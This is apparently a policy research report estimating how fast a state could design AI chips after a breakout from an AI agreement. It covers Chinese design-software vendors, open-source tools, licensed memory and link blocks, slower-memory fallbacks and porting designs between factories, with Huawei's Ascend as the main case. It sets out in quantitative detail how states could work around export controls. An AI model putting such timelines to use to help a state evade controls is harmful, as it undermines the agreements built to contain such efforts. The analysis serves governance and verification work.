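Empyrean's accounts give mixed support. It spent 411 million yuan on research in the first half of 2026, or 73% of its revenue, compared with an industry norm that Kleinhans puts at just over 35%. But its revenue grew only 13% in that half-year, even though the 2025 cut-off had recently shown Chinese chip designers the risk of relying on American vendors. If customers had been switching in large numbers, revenue should have grown faster. Government grants of 53 million yuan exceeded its profit of 27 million for the first nine months, according to 张 (2026), in *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技*.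 The state is paying for part of the effort, and might have done so without the controls.

Kleinhans thought controls on design software could hold back Chinese chip design in the medium term. Kleinhans expected good Chinese substitutes for particular steps, but no Chinese competitor that covered the whole flow before 2030, least of all for the most advanced chips. New competitors are at a disadvantage because large vendors can spread their research costs over many customers, engineers dislike learning new programs, and factories prefer to support only a few sets of tools. Empyrean is also much smaller than Synopsys, with 1,527 employees in mid-2026 compared with more than 16,000 at Synopsys in 2022.

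The forecast has held up well so far, since the Chinese successes are mostly in single steps. But some of its reasons apply less in a breakout. A government could order engineers to switch tools and tell its factory to support one set, and it would not care about profit. AI coding agents could also write replacement software faster than Kleinhans could have expected in 2022, but they would still need the factory's measurements and real designs to test it on. Empyrean announced a partnership with Chinese AI model companies in December 2026. 证券时报 reported that its chairman, Liu Weiping, warned people to separate real uses of AI in design software from hype.

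Reinsch and Junusova, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, see a slow decline in the American vendors' market share and warn that the vendors could lose an important source of revenue. But Reinsch and Junusova consider shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement more serious threats to US economic security in chip design than Chinese substitution. The industry's trade body, which would gain from looser controls, helped fund the paper, so the finding that substitution is a lesser threat is more credible than the opposite finding would have been.

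The controls probably sped up Chinese development, though nobody can measure well by how much. Brief or reversible controls may be the worst kind for the governments that impose them, because they give customers a reason to prepare but end before those customers run out of working software. The Edge Singapore describes the 2025 episode as the moment when Washington made export controls negotiable in trade talks, which Beijing had long wanted.

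An agreement on AI therefore benefits if vendors keep supplying a state while it complies, because the state's companies then have less reason to move to domestic tools and a cut-off at withdrawal will delay them more. But these sales also improve the designs the state owns when it withdraws, so the benefit is largest for states that are not allowed to make AI chips during the agreement.

### Open-source tools

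Nobody can revoke open-source software once a state has copied it. The best-known complete open-source layout system is OpenROAD, which a team led by the University of California, San Diego, began developing in 2018 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It takes a netlist through placement, routing and timing analysis. Designers usually combine it with Yosys for synthesis, Verilator for simulation, and KLayout or Magic for physical checks.

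Students, researchers and hobbyists have made hundreds of chips with OpenROAD, nearly all on 130- and 180-nanometre processes. Its developers have also produced layouts for GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process, but measured results from chips made on it are scarce. Most published 7-nanometre layouts use ASAP7, an imitation process that Arizona State University created for teaching and research, so no factory can make chips from them. The assessor can therefore treat OpenROAD as well established at 130 nanometres and as an early demonstration at 12, but has no comparable evidence at 7.

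Open-source design tools mostly lack data and support for the newest design rules. Factories keep their advanced process files secret and do not write them for open-source programs. A state that owned a factory could translate its own files, but it would then have to add whatever OpenROAD lacks for printing a layer in several passes and check the results against real chips. Kleinhans expects open-source tools to help mainly with older processes, where they make chip design cheaper, and not to weaken the big vendors' position at the leading edge.

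OpenROAD could still save a state time, because the state's engineers would start from working code that they are free to change. Verification may gain the most, since companies already use Verilator on large designs and it does not depend on the manufacturing process. Outside help may become scarcer, because in July 2026 Siemens agreed to buy Precision Innovations, a company that grew out of the OpenROAD project (Hsiao, 2026, *Siemens to acquire Precision Innovations for AI-powered chip planning*). The published code remains free to use, but some of the people who know it best may soon work for one of the three main vendors.

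### States other than China

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European countries have capable small vendors but no complete set of domestic tools for designing a 7-nanometre digital chip. Japan's Zuken is strong in circuit boards, and Jedat sells software for analogue layout. Taiwan had a significant vendor, SpringSoft, until Synopsys bought it in 2012. India has thousands of engineers who develop tools for Synopsys and Cadence, but those companies own the code.

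These states could turn to Chinese vendors. Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, sees South Korea as a possible market, and Empyrean already has customers abroad. If the United States cut off sales, these states would still have a second supplier, unless Beijing belonged to the same agreement and stopped sales too. Even with Chinese help, a new customer would have to adapt the tools to a factory where they had never been used. Samsung's 4-nanometre process uses EUV machines, which Chinese vendors have had little chance to work with at home.

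Without Chinese tools, the state would have to finish its layout before its licence keys expired or stop work on it. In the formula above, q would be the time needed to build a working tool chain, probably years for an advanced process. An assessor should then treat the expiry of the keys as a deadline for the whole design. South Korea would not need to meet that deadline, because it already makes a suitable AI chip at home. The deadline would constrain Japan most, because its 2-nanometre factory has no AI chip design of its own and uses transistors for which Chinese tools have little or no production record.

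## Memory and interface blocks the design depends on

A team with working design software still needs parts that the software can't generate. An AI chip's computing core has to connect to memory and to other chips, and most companies license the blocks that make those connections from a few foreign vendors. If a state lacks one of these blocks for its own factory's process, designing it may take longer than the rest of the layout. Huawei is well placed because it already has the blocks it needs in production at SMIC. A state with an advanced factory but no accelerator of its own is much more exposed.

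### What an accelerator needs besides its core

Every layout uses standard cells and on-chip memory. Both are hard blocks, which the factory or a partner such as Arm or Synopsys draws for each process. The memory comes from a memory compiler, a program that builds arrays of the requested size from cells that engineers drew by hand. A factory that already sells processors must have these blocks.

The connection to high-bandwidth memory has two parts. The controller, which decides the order of reads and writes, is usually soft. The physical layer, or PHY, which drives the wires, is hard. Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY*, an entry in an online catalogue of design blocks, describes Alphawave's PHY for HBM3, the generation of memory in Nvidia's H100, as a finished layout. Synopsys sells a PHY for three TSMC processes, according to Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY in TSMC (N5, N6, N7)*, but that PHY would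 not be usable at SMIC.

High-speed serial links (SerDes) convert the wide streams of data inside a chip into very fast streams on a few wires. Accelerators use them to exchange data with each other. PCIe, the standard connection between an accelerator and its host computer, relies on the same kind of circuit. Siemens' *Chiplet IP on TSMC 3DFabric* lists an Alphawave PCIe block with a hard analogue layer and a soft logic layer. Die-to-die links connect pieces of silicon inside one package, often using the UCIe standard.

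An accelerator also needs a few ordinary processor cores to start it up and hand out work. Arm sells most such cores as code, so a licensee can lay them out for any process. RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use, is the main alternative.

| Block | Form | Main foreign vendors | Best evidence of a Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cells, on-chip memory | Hard | Factories, Arm, Synopsys | In every chip SMIC makes |
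| HBM connection | Hard PHY, soft controller | Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave, GUC | Ascend 950 in production; UniVista test chip |
| Serial links | Hard analogue part, soft logic | Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave | Ascend 950 in production; Innosilicon and UniVista blocks |
| PCIe | Hard analogue part, soft logic | Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave | Innosilicon and UniVista blocks |
| Die-to-die links | Mostly hard | Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave | Ascend 910C in production; Innosilicon block |
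| Processor cores | Soft | Arm | Huawei's own cores; RISC-V cores |

Huawei's products are the strongest evidence in the last column. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reports that the 910C entered mass production in early 2025. The 910C joins two processors, which shows that Huawei can design a die-to-die link, but TSMC made many of those processors, so they are weaker evidence that the link works on a Chinese process. The 950 is better evidence for the memory connection and the serial links.

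Smaller Chinese designers depend more on vendors. Innosilicon, a Chinese supplier of interface blocks, announced in July 2020 that customers were mass-producing chips with its high-speed interfaces on SMIC's 14-nanometre process (Innosilicon (2020)). SMIC had started volume production on that process less than a year earlier, so Innosilicon must have worked on the blocks while the process was still in development. Innosilicon also offers an HBM3 connection for SMIC, according to Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY&Controller_SMIC*, but a catalogue entry doesn't prove that anyone has made a chip with it. The company says it has proven blocks from 28 down to 3 nanometres on TSMC's processes (Innosilicon (2025)), but that doesn't show that they work on SMIC's.

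UniVista is the other main candidate. Huanqiu reported that in June 2025 it had an HBM3/E test chip running at 9,600 megabits per second on each wire, and its own 32-gigabit serial link. The company says its interfaces support advanced processes in China and abroad and that several customers have taped out chips with them. At least one smaller Chinese design house was still developing a 112-gigabit link for China's most advanced process in 2026. The Chinese vendors are also small. Kundojjala and colleagues put Synopsys's annual block revenue at $1.7 billion and Cadence's at more than $0.7 billion, while VeriSilicon, the largest block vendor in mainland China, earned about $0.1 billion in 2025.

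### Why high-speed hard blocks take so long

At 9,600 megabits per second, each bit lasts about a tenth of a billionth of a second, and the receiver has to sample all 1,024 data wires of an HBM3 stack within that time. As the chip warms up, changes in its transistors alter signal strength and clock timing, so the PHY has to keep adjusting itself. Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY IP at 7nm* describes a fully custom analogue design that makes these corrections without interrupting data flow.

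Engineers draw such a circuit by hand, simulate it with the factory's transistor models, and make a small test chip, because the models are least reliable at these speeds. They package the test chip with real memory and measure the "eye", the gap that remains when an instrument overlays millions of ones and zeros. If the eye is too narrow, the receiver will misread some bits, so the team revises the circuit and makes another test chip. A state cut off from foreign memory may have trouble getting the right stacks even for testing.

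Companies rarely publish how long this takes, but several cases give a partial answer.

| Block | What the dates cover | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys HBM4 connection | From publication of the HBM4 standard (April 2025) to a measured test chip (February 2026) | 10 months, plus design work before the standard |
| GUC HBM4 connection | From tape-out of a test chip (April 2025) to a demonstration with memory (April 2026) | 12 months, without the design work |
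| Synopsys blocks for high-performance chips | From lost sales in its 2025 financial year to the expected remedy in the second half of the next | About a year |
| UniVista HBM3/E connection | From the company's first year (2021) to a working test chip (June 2025) | About 4 years, alongside nearly 40 products |
| Huawei UnifiedBus links | From the start of research (2019) to the published version 2.0 (September 2025) | 6 years, for a whole communication system |

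Murdock (2026) reports the Synopsys measurement of 9.2 gigabits per second in *World's First HBM4 IP Test Chip*. The dates for GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, come from its tape-out announcement, covered in IC-Online's *GUC Successfully Tapes Out World's First HBM4 IP Using TSMC N3P Process*, and from DIGITIMES's report of the later demonstration. A demonstration can come months after the first successful measurement, so 12 months is an upper limit on the time from tape-out to that measurement.

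A reasonable estimate from these cases is that an experienced team would need 12 to 20 months to go from the first circuit to a measured block. That allows six to nine months for design, three to five for making the wafers, and three to six for packaging and measurement. An inexperienced team could need three or four years. The estimate is a judgement, because none of the five cases follows a single block from design through measurement.

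A hurried state could shorten this by skipping the test chip. Suppose the block takes nine months to design, seven to make and measure as a test chip, and two to fit into the finished layout, while the rest of the layout takes seven months in parallel. A cautious team would order its masks in month 18, while a team that put the untested block straight into the full chip would order them in month 11. If the block fails, a respin delays the product by 6 to 12 months, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, so the corrected chip would arrive anywhere from one month before the cautious team's to five months after it.

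The assessor should therefore assume that a state in a hurry will gamble, and use month 11 in the design-delay formula. The risk of failure should then be counted in the period after the masks. A connection that misses its target may still work at a lower speed, so a failure need not be total.

### What a licence allows after supply ends

Blocks a customer has already downloaded keep working after a cut-off. A hard block in a finished chip is part of the layout, and the vendor cannot disable it by withdrawing a key.

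A licence usually permits less than a customer could physically do with the block. It typically covers a named chip or a set of uses, and lasts as long as that chip is in production. Vendors charge an upfront fee and often a royalty on each chip sold. Under Arm's Flexible Access programme, for example, customers pay a yearly fee to try many designs, and royalties begin only at production.

| Use after a cut-off | Under a typical contract | In practice |
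|---|---|---|
| Making more of an existing chip | Allowed while royalties continue | Possible |
| Putting the block in a new chip on the same process | Needs a new licence | Possible if the state holds the full files |
| Moving a hard block to another process | Needs a new product from the vendor | The state must design its own |
| Fixes, new versions and help with faults | End with the support contract, or at once under export controls | The state's engineers must manage alone |

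A government that has left an agreement may ignore the license contract, so having a block's files matters more than having the right to use them. Some customers don't have the full files, because vendors may give the designer only a block's outline and timing data and have the factory insert the real layout just before it makes the masks. A Chinese company that used TSMC in this way would have a chip layout that is missing the insides of those blocks.

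Soft blocks can also become unusable if the state loses its design software, because vendors often encrypt the code so that only approved programs can read it. Frozen RTL that contains encrypted blocks may therefore be useless in Chinese tools, even though the rest is plain text. An assessor who places a state at level 1 should check whether its engineers can read the whole design. Replacing an encrypted memory controller is mostly logic design and verification, so it should take less time than designing a new PHY.

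### Licensed blocks under US controls

The 2025 restrictions interrupted sales of blocks for less time than sales of software. Synopsys resumed selling blocks by mid-June, though only to existing customers, according to Wang's *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs*. The company had evidently decided within two weeks of halting sales that the government's letter did not require it to withhold blocks. Governments that want a cut-off to include blocks would have to say so explicitly.

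Losing access to foreign factories probably did more harm. Synopsys's head of investor relations told Wang that new regulations had halted the development of many AI chips, leaving many licensed blocks unused. This would be expected if customers had licensed hard blocks for TSMC processes they could no longer use. Chinese customers are also moving away from Synopsys. Its revenue in China, excluding the newly bought Ansys, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year, which Kundojjala and colleagues attribute partly to local vendors gaining customers at older processes.

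Controls on processor cores have lasted longer. Arm suspended business with Huawei in May 2019, after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Later that year, Arm concluded that its newer designs were of British origin and that it could keep supplying them. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its fastest server cores, the Neoverse V series, to Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

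These restrictions barely limit an AI chip. Its control cores don't need to be fast, and RISC-V cores are available without a licence from Arm. Fast cores matter more for the host computer beside the accelerator, and Huawei has designed its own for that too. Xu said Huawei's Kunpeng 950 server processor, planned for early 2026, would use one of these, called LinxiCore.

### Slower memory

If a state has no HBM connection for its process, it can use a simpler type of memory. Let B be the memory bandwidth in trillions of bytes per second (TB/s), P the chip's speed in thousands of trillions of operations per second, and n the number of bytes that training moves for every thousand operations. If memory is the only limit, the share of the chip's speed that training can use is

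U = min(1, B / (n × P))

The value of n depends on the model and the programmers' skill. Nvidia's H100 has 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth for 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 1.7 bytes per thousand operations, and companies have trained many leading models on it. Huawei's training chip, the 950DT, has 4 bytes per thousand. The table uses both values for a processor with the speed of the Ascend 950 (P = 1). The last five rows assume 512 data wires, as on the largest graphics cards.

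| Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Usable speed if n = 1.7 | Usable speed if n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiZQ 2.0 (Ascend 950DT) | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |
| HiBL 1.0 (Ascend 950PR) | 1.6 | 94% | 40% |
| GDDR7 graphics memory at 28 gigabits per wire | 1.8 | 100% | 45% |
| GDDR6 graphics memory at 16 gigabits | 1.0 | 60% | 26% |
| LPDDR6 phone memory at 14.4 gigabits | 0.9 | 54% | 23% |
| LPDDR5X phone memory at 10 gigabits | 0.64 | 38% | 16% |
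| LPDDR5 phone memory at 6.4 gigabits | 0.41 | 24% | 10% |

Phone memory (LPDDR) is worth considering because the interface block for it may already exist. A factory that makes phone processors has a working LPDDR block on that process, and designers could place eight copies of a typical 64-wire block around an AI core. LPDDR chips also don't need the advanced packaging that HBM requires. Faster LPDDR blocks are on sale in China. Innosilicon has delivered an LPDDR6 block rated at 14.4 gigabits per second to a customer (Campbell, 2026, *Innosilicon ships 14.4 Gbps LPDDR6 IP to its first customers*).

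The earlier example training run needs 13,000 H100s, or about 26,000 chips as fast as the 950. With LPDDR5X memory, it would need 69,000 chips if n is 1.7 and about 160,000 if n is 4. At Huawei's 2026 rate of 950 production, making the larger number of chips would take three to eight weeks instead of nine days. A factory making 40,000 chips a year would need 21 months to four years instead of eight months. Slower memory is therefore a workable fallback for a large producer but could ruin a small one's breakout.

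Calculating with shorter numbers does not remove the memory bandwidth bottleneck. A chip like the 950 works twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, but each number takes half the bytes, so the chip needs the same bandwidth to stay busy. Shorter numbers do save memory space, which helps more with running a finished model than with training a new one. In TrendForce's example, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes in a normal 16-bit format and 35 gigabytes in a 4-bit one.

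### Memory and interface from the same company

Huawei avoided the problem by developing its own memory along with the connection. The two versions of the 950 differ only in memory and launch date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. If each version has four stacks with the usual 1,024 wires per stack, HiBL needs 3.1 gigabits per second on each wire and HiZQ needs 7.8. HiBL, the cheaper memory, would then run at about the speed of much older HBM, which is considerably easier to achieve. A state in a hurry could likewise design a connection for the fast memory and start production with whatever slower memory it has.

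A company that controls both the memory and the processor can also depart from the international standard. The investment newsletter Convequity, in *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, suggests that HiZQ stacks sit on a logic chip of Huawei's own design, which would do some of the memory controller's work. This is conjecture, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* notes that Huawei had not disclosed how it makes the memory. If the guess is right, ordinary HBM might not be compatible with the 950, in which case losing Huawei's memory supply would stop production of the chip even if the state had other stacks in storage.

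A stockpile of older memory can make an older memory interface (PHY) more valuable than a new one. Chinese companies had built up about 11.4 million HBM stacks from Samsung before export controls tightened, according to TechPowerUp (2025). That is enough for 1.4 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each, though much of the stockpile has since gone into finished chips. HBM4 stacks could not replace the stockpiled ones, because HBM4 has twice as many data wires and a PHY for HBM3 cannot drive it.

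### Fewer or slower links

Slow links matter when thousands of chips train one model together, because they must exchange results at every step. Let c be the share of each step that goes on communication when the links run at full speed, and k how many times slower the replacement links are. If chips wait for the exchange to finish, they train at

1 / ((1 − c) + c × k)

of their former speed. The Ascend 950 has 2 TB/s of links. Assuming that Huawei counts both directions, 72 lanes at 112 gigabits would provide this. A team with only a 32-gigabit block would need 250 lanes, which probably wouldn't fit around the edge of the chip.

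| Links | Total bandwidth (TB/s) | Training speed if c = 10% | Training speed if c = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 lanes at 112 gigabits | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 72 lanes at 56 gigabits | 1.0 | 91% | 80% |
| 72 lanes at 32 gigabits | 0.58 | 80% | 62% |
| One 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection | 0.13 | 40% | 21% |

Halving link bandwidth reduces speed by at most a fifth in these cases, so a state could use an older serial link with little loss. Relying on PCIe alone is much slower, although programmers could recover some of the loss by making chips exchange results less often. Innosilicon already had 32-, 56- and 64-gigabit links while it was still developing a 112-gigabit one, according to Design & Reuse's *芯动科技高性能计算“三件套”IP解决方案行业领先*.

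Huawei does not need a vendor for the interface that links its chips, because it has its own, called UnifiedBus. According to China Electronics News, UnifiedBus lets chips in different cabinets read each other's memory directly, whereas ordinary systems repackage the data for a network and unpack it on arrival.

### Blocks in other states

Taiwan and South Korea have companies that design these connections. GUC's HBM4 connection works on a TSMC 3-nanometre process, and the South Korean vendor OpenEdges has made a 7-nanometre test chip for HBM3, according to a company release on TechPowerUp. Rebellions' accelerator already runs on a Samsung process with HBM, so its blocks cannot delay a breakout in South Korea.

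Japan is in a weaker position. Rapidus's 2-nanometre process is new, so chip designers will need hard blocks drawn for it. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Cadence has formed a partnership with Rapidus, so an American company may supply many of these blocks. If Washington stopped that supply before the blocks were finished, Japan would have to design its own memory and link connections. That would take 12 to 20 months, which could be longer than laying out the rest of the chip. If Cadence had already delivered the complete files, Japan would lose only updates and support.

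## Moving an existing design to a different factory's process

A state at level 2 has a working AI chip design, but the design was made for another factory's process. Engineers have to port it before the state's own factory can make the chip. If every hard block already exists for the new process, the port should take about five to eight months. If the team has to design a memory connection first, the port will probably take at least a year.

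### The steps of a port

Engineers start by loading the new factory's design kit into their software and running a small, familiar circuit through every step to find wrong settings early. A wrong setting takes a few days to fix if they find it in the first month, but they have to redo much of the layout if they find it at sign-off.

Synthesis software then reads the existing RTL and picks gates from the new cell library, which may lack cells that the old design used. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, explain that TSMC's N6 process offers a dense library with two fins per transistor and a faster one with three. Fins are the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current. In Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, made on SMIC's N+3, they found only two-fin cells. SMIC may have other cells that Huawei did not use. If it has none, a team that used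 TSMC's fast cells on the slowest signal paths would have to lower the clock speed or change the RTL to spread the calculation over two clock cycles.

Next, engineers recreate the on-chip memories with the new factory's memory compiler, which can produce arrays of the same capacity but with different shapes and speeds. If an array takes one clock cycle longer to deliver its data, engineers have to adjust the logic around it and verify that logic again. They also replace each hard block, such as the HBM connection, with an equivalent for the new process.

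Engineers have to redo the floor plan, placement and routing because every part has a different size on the new process. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that placement and routing take two to three months. Moving to a less dense process also makes the chip larger. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's N3P fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre and SMIC's N+3 fits 113 million. At that ratio, a 600-square-millimetre processor on N3P would need about 1,190 square millimetres on N+3, but the largest single processor a factory can print is about 850 square millimetres. The team would have to remove cores or split the processor in two, which is closer to a redesign than a port. A chip with a lot of on-chip memory would probably grow less, because memory arrays have shrunk less than logic in recent processes.

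The team then runs sign-off checks using the new factory's rules and timing data. A cautious team also makes a test chip, with the new hard blocks and perhaps one core, before taping out the full design.

| Part of the design | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes, unless the chip becomes too large |
| RTL | Yes, with changes around memories and slow paths |
| Verification tests | Yes, though the team reruns those that cover changed logic |
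| Soft blocks | Yes, if the team's software can read the code |
| Compilers and AI programs | Yes, if the cores work as before |
| Firmware for memory and links | Only in part, because the new blocks need different tuning |
| Cells, on-chip memories and hard blocks | No |
| Netlist, floor plan, layout, sign-off and masks | No |
| Factory test patterns | No, because they depend on the netlist |

### Why a port is shorter than a new design

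Kundojjala and colleagues divide the 12 to 24 months of an advanced chip design into verification (65%, or 8 to 15 months), implementation (30%, or 4 to 7 months) and physical verification (5%, or about a month). A port skips most of the verification stage but repeats implementation and physical verification, which together make up 35% of the schedule, or 4.2 to 8.4 months.

The saving is possible because most verification doesn't depend on the factory. Engineers can run the routine check of the new netlist against the RTL instead of repeating months of simulation. They do need to retest any logic that changed during the port. If that meant repeating a fifth of the verification, it would take 1.6 to 3 months, mostly in parallel with layout work. An AI chip also consists largely of copies of one core, so engineers can lay out that core once and repeat it.

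This calculation doesn't apply to hard blocks such as the HBM connection. An experienced team needs an estimated 12 to 20 months to design and measure a new one, which is longer than the rest of the port takes.

### From TSMC to SMIC: the Ascend 910

Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910, is the best-documented case of a state's leading AI chip losing access to the factory that made it. TSMC manufactured the chip on N7+, a 7-nanometre process that uses EUV machines for a few layers. According to TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyse them, the main processor measured 456 square millimetres and connected to four channels of HBM. It contained 16 Arm-compatible cores that Huawei had reused from a server processor. Most of the input and output circuits were on a separate 168-square-millimetre piece of silicon.

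In May 2020 the United States barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips designed by HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary. In August it extended the rule to all chips for Huawei. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SMIC had been working on its N+2 process since at least early 2020. SMIC was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier.

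The new version, the Ascend 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, 29 months after the first cut-off. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the documents for the two generations and concluded that Huawei needed "at least two years" to redesign the chip and make it in China. The table combines CSET's figures with the processor sizes in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

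| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance | 2019 | October 2022 (documents) |
| Process | TSMC N7+ | SMIC N+2, and TSMC 7 nm for some |
| Active AI cores | 30 to 32 | 20 to 25 |
| Vector units per core | 1 | 2 |
| Largest shared on-chip cache | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 320 | 400 |
| Size of main processor | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |

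Huawei changed far more than a port requires. It gave each core a second vector unit, which handles calculations on lists of numbers, made the shared cache six times larger and moved to a faster type of HBM. CSET attributes half of the reported gain in speed to a higher clock speed, a quarter to the extra vector units and a quarter to a change in how Huawei counts operations. Counted the new way, the old chip would reach 340 trillion operations per second, so the real improvement was about 18%.

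Published photographs appear to show 25 cores on a processor 46% larger than the original. That doesn't fit well with either reason CSET suggested for the smaller number of cores. One was that manufacturing faults at SMIC might have disabled some of 32 cores, and the other was that Huawei might have designed a smaller processor so that more would fit on a wafer. Yield probably did play some part, since Huawei's documents first gave its top model 25 active cores and later 24, which would let the company sell processors with one faulty core.

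The larger processor does about a fifth less computing per square millimetre than the old one. The extra cache explains part of this, and SMIC's process may explain some of the rest. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes, because SMIC may not have made the processor in the photographs. According to SemiAnalysis, every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained by April 2025 contained TSMC processors that Huawei had bought through another company. If TSMC and SMIC made the same design, Huawei's engineers laid it out for both factories within a few years.

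Estimates of the yield also conflict. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports, citing sources, that about 20% of SMIC's 910B processors were fully functional in early 2025, or 16 of the 80 on each wafer. The Financial Times reported 40%. Nvidia got about 41.5% when it moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. By the yield formula used earlier, a 20% yield implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre and a 40% yield implies 0.14. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reports the lower defect rate for phone processors on N+2, citing sources in China, which gives the Financial Times figure some support. At the higher defect rate, a processor of the original size would have yielded about 33%, giving SMIC 40 good ones from the 120 on a wafer instead of 16.

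Huawei has not said when it began or finished the SMIC layout, so we don't know how long the design work took. The 29 months also include waiting for SMIC's process to mature and adding the new features. Vendors of American design software could not renew Huawei's licences in this period, which may have slowed the engineers further. A document from October 2022 doesn't prove that SMIC was making the chip by then. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Huawei made no AI chips between losing access to TSMC and 2024.

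The two dates could both be roughly right if the design was ready well before the factory could make it in volume. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, report that SMIC struggled to start production and that Huawei depended on processors from TSMC through 2024 and 2025. In September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie expected SMIC to need about two more years before it could make large AI processors. SMIC's manufacturing therefore seems to have delayed Huawei's processors more than Huawei's design work did.

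An assessor should treat 29 months as a rough ceiling on Td, the design time in the delay formula, for a strong team that lost its factory, improved the chip along the way and had no current software licences. Using it as Td itself would double-count the months when SMIC was still developing its process, which the formula already includes in Tf, the time the factory needs.

### Other chips that changed factories

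Companies have moved chips between processes under easier conditions, and most of these cases show a small penalty.

Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make its A9 processor for the iPhone 6s, which went on sale in September 2015. Samsung used a 14-nanometre process and TSMC a 16-nanometre one. The teardown company Chipworks measured the Samsung version at 96 square millimetres and the TSMC version at 104.5, about 9% larger. Apple said that battery life in normal use varied by only 2 to 3% between phones, although some demanding benchmark tests showed a larger gap. Both versions were ready for the launch, so making the second did not delay the phone. A company that prepares two layouts in parallel mainly needs more engineers to produce the second one.

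Intel's 10-nanometre process was years late and desktop computers still needed a faster processor, so engineers reworked the core from the 10-nanometre Ice Lake laptop chips for the older 14-nanometre process. Ice Lake laptops went on sale in autumn 2019, and the reworked design, Rocket Lake, in March 2021. The top desktop model dropped from ten cores to eight, while the silicon grew from about 206 to 276 square millimetres and used a lot of power under heavy loads. But Rocket Lake reached 5.3 gigahertz, well above any Ice Lake laptop chip, because Intel had spent years refining the older process. The 18 months between the products are only a rough guide to how long the port took, because Intel did not publish a start date and also changed other parts of the chip.

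Tesla's AI5, a more recent case, is itself an AI accelerator, intended first for robots and Tesla's AI computing clusters. TSMC will make one version on a 3-nanometre process, and Samsung will make another on a 2-nanometre process in Texas. IT之家's *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said in April 2026 that Tesla had sent the design to both manufacturers, and that Samsung then adapted it to its own process. A Samsung engineer announced the tape-out on LinkedIn in July and later deleted the post, according to Nam's *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (2026). Samsung's tape-out came several months after TSMC's, according to Shilov's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (2026).

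Samsung took at least three months, from April to July, to adapt the design, and it may have started earlier on previous versions. The size of the penalty is also unclear. Musk expected the two versions to differ slightly, whereas *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC* (Jin, 2026) calls them very different. Neither version had reached volume production by late November. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) attributes possible delays to a shortage of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, which suggests that the design was not what held Tesla up.

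Huawei has also moved phone processor cores between two SMIC processes. Ahmad and Wagner found that the middle-sized core in the Kirin 9030, on N+3, was almost unchanged from its predecessor on N+2 but about 22% smaller. The cells on N+3 are 9.5% shorter and the transistor gates are 9.5% closer together, which accounts for 18 of the 22 percentage points (1 − 0.905² = 0.18). Better layout probably accounts for the rest. Huawei launched phones with the two chips about a year apart.

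| Chip | Move | Time between versions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A9 | Samsung 14 nm and TSMC 16 nm in parallel | None | One version 9% larger |
| Intel Rocket Lake | Intel 10 nm to 14 nm | 18 months between products | Two fewer cores on a larger chip, high power use |
| Tesla AI5 | TSMC 3 nm and Samsung 2 nm | Several months between tape-outs | Disputed |
| Huawei Kirin cores | SMIC N+2 to N+3 | About a year between phones | None, cores became smaller |
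| Huawei Ascend 910 | TSMC N7+ to SMIC N+2 | At least 29 months | Larger processor, low yield |

The successful cases had advantages that a state in a breakout may lack. Apple and Tesla worked with willing factories and had full vendor support, and Intel owned its factories, its process files and most of its blocks. Their experience is a good guide for a state with similar resources, such as the United States. For a state that has to develop its own blocks or use unfamiliar software, it shows only the shortest time the move could plausibly take.

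### Software that automates a port

Programs such as Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus could shorten a port of digital logic. They run synthesis and layout many times with different settings, learn which settings work, and can use what they learn on one design to give the next a better start. When Cadence launched Cerebrus in 2021, it claimed the program made engineers up to ten times more productive and improved power, performance and area by up to 20%. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers using DSO.ai had more than tripled their productivity and cut power by as much as 25%.

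These figures describe the best results, and they measure productivity, not elapsed time. If one engineer can do the work of three, a company may use a smaller team and finish on the same date. The software also barely changes some steps, such as checking the process files and testing silicon.

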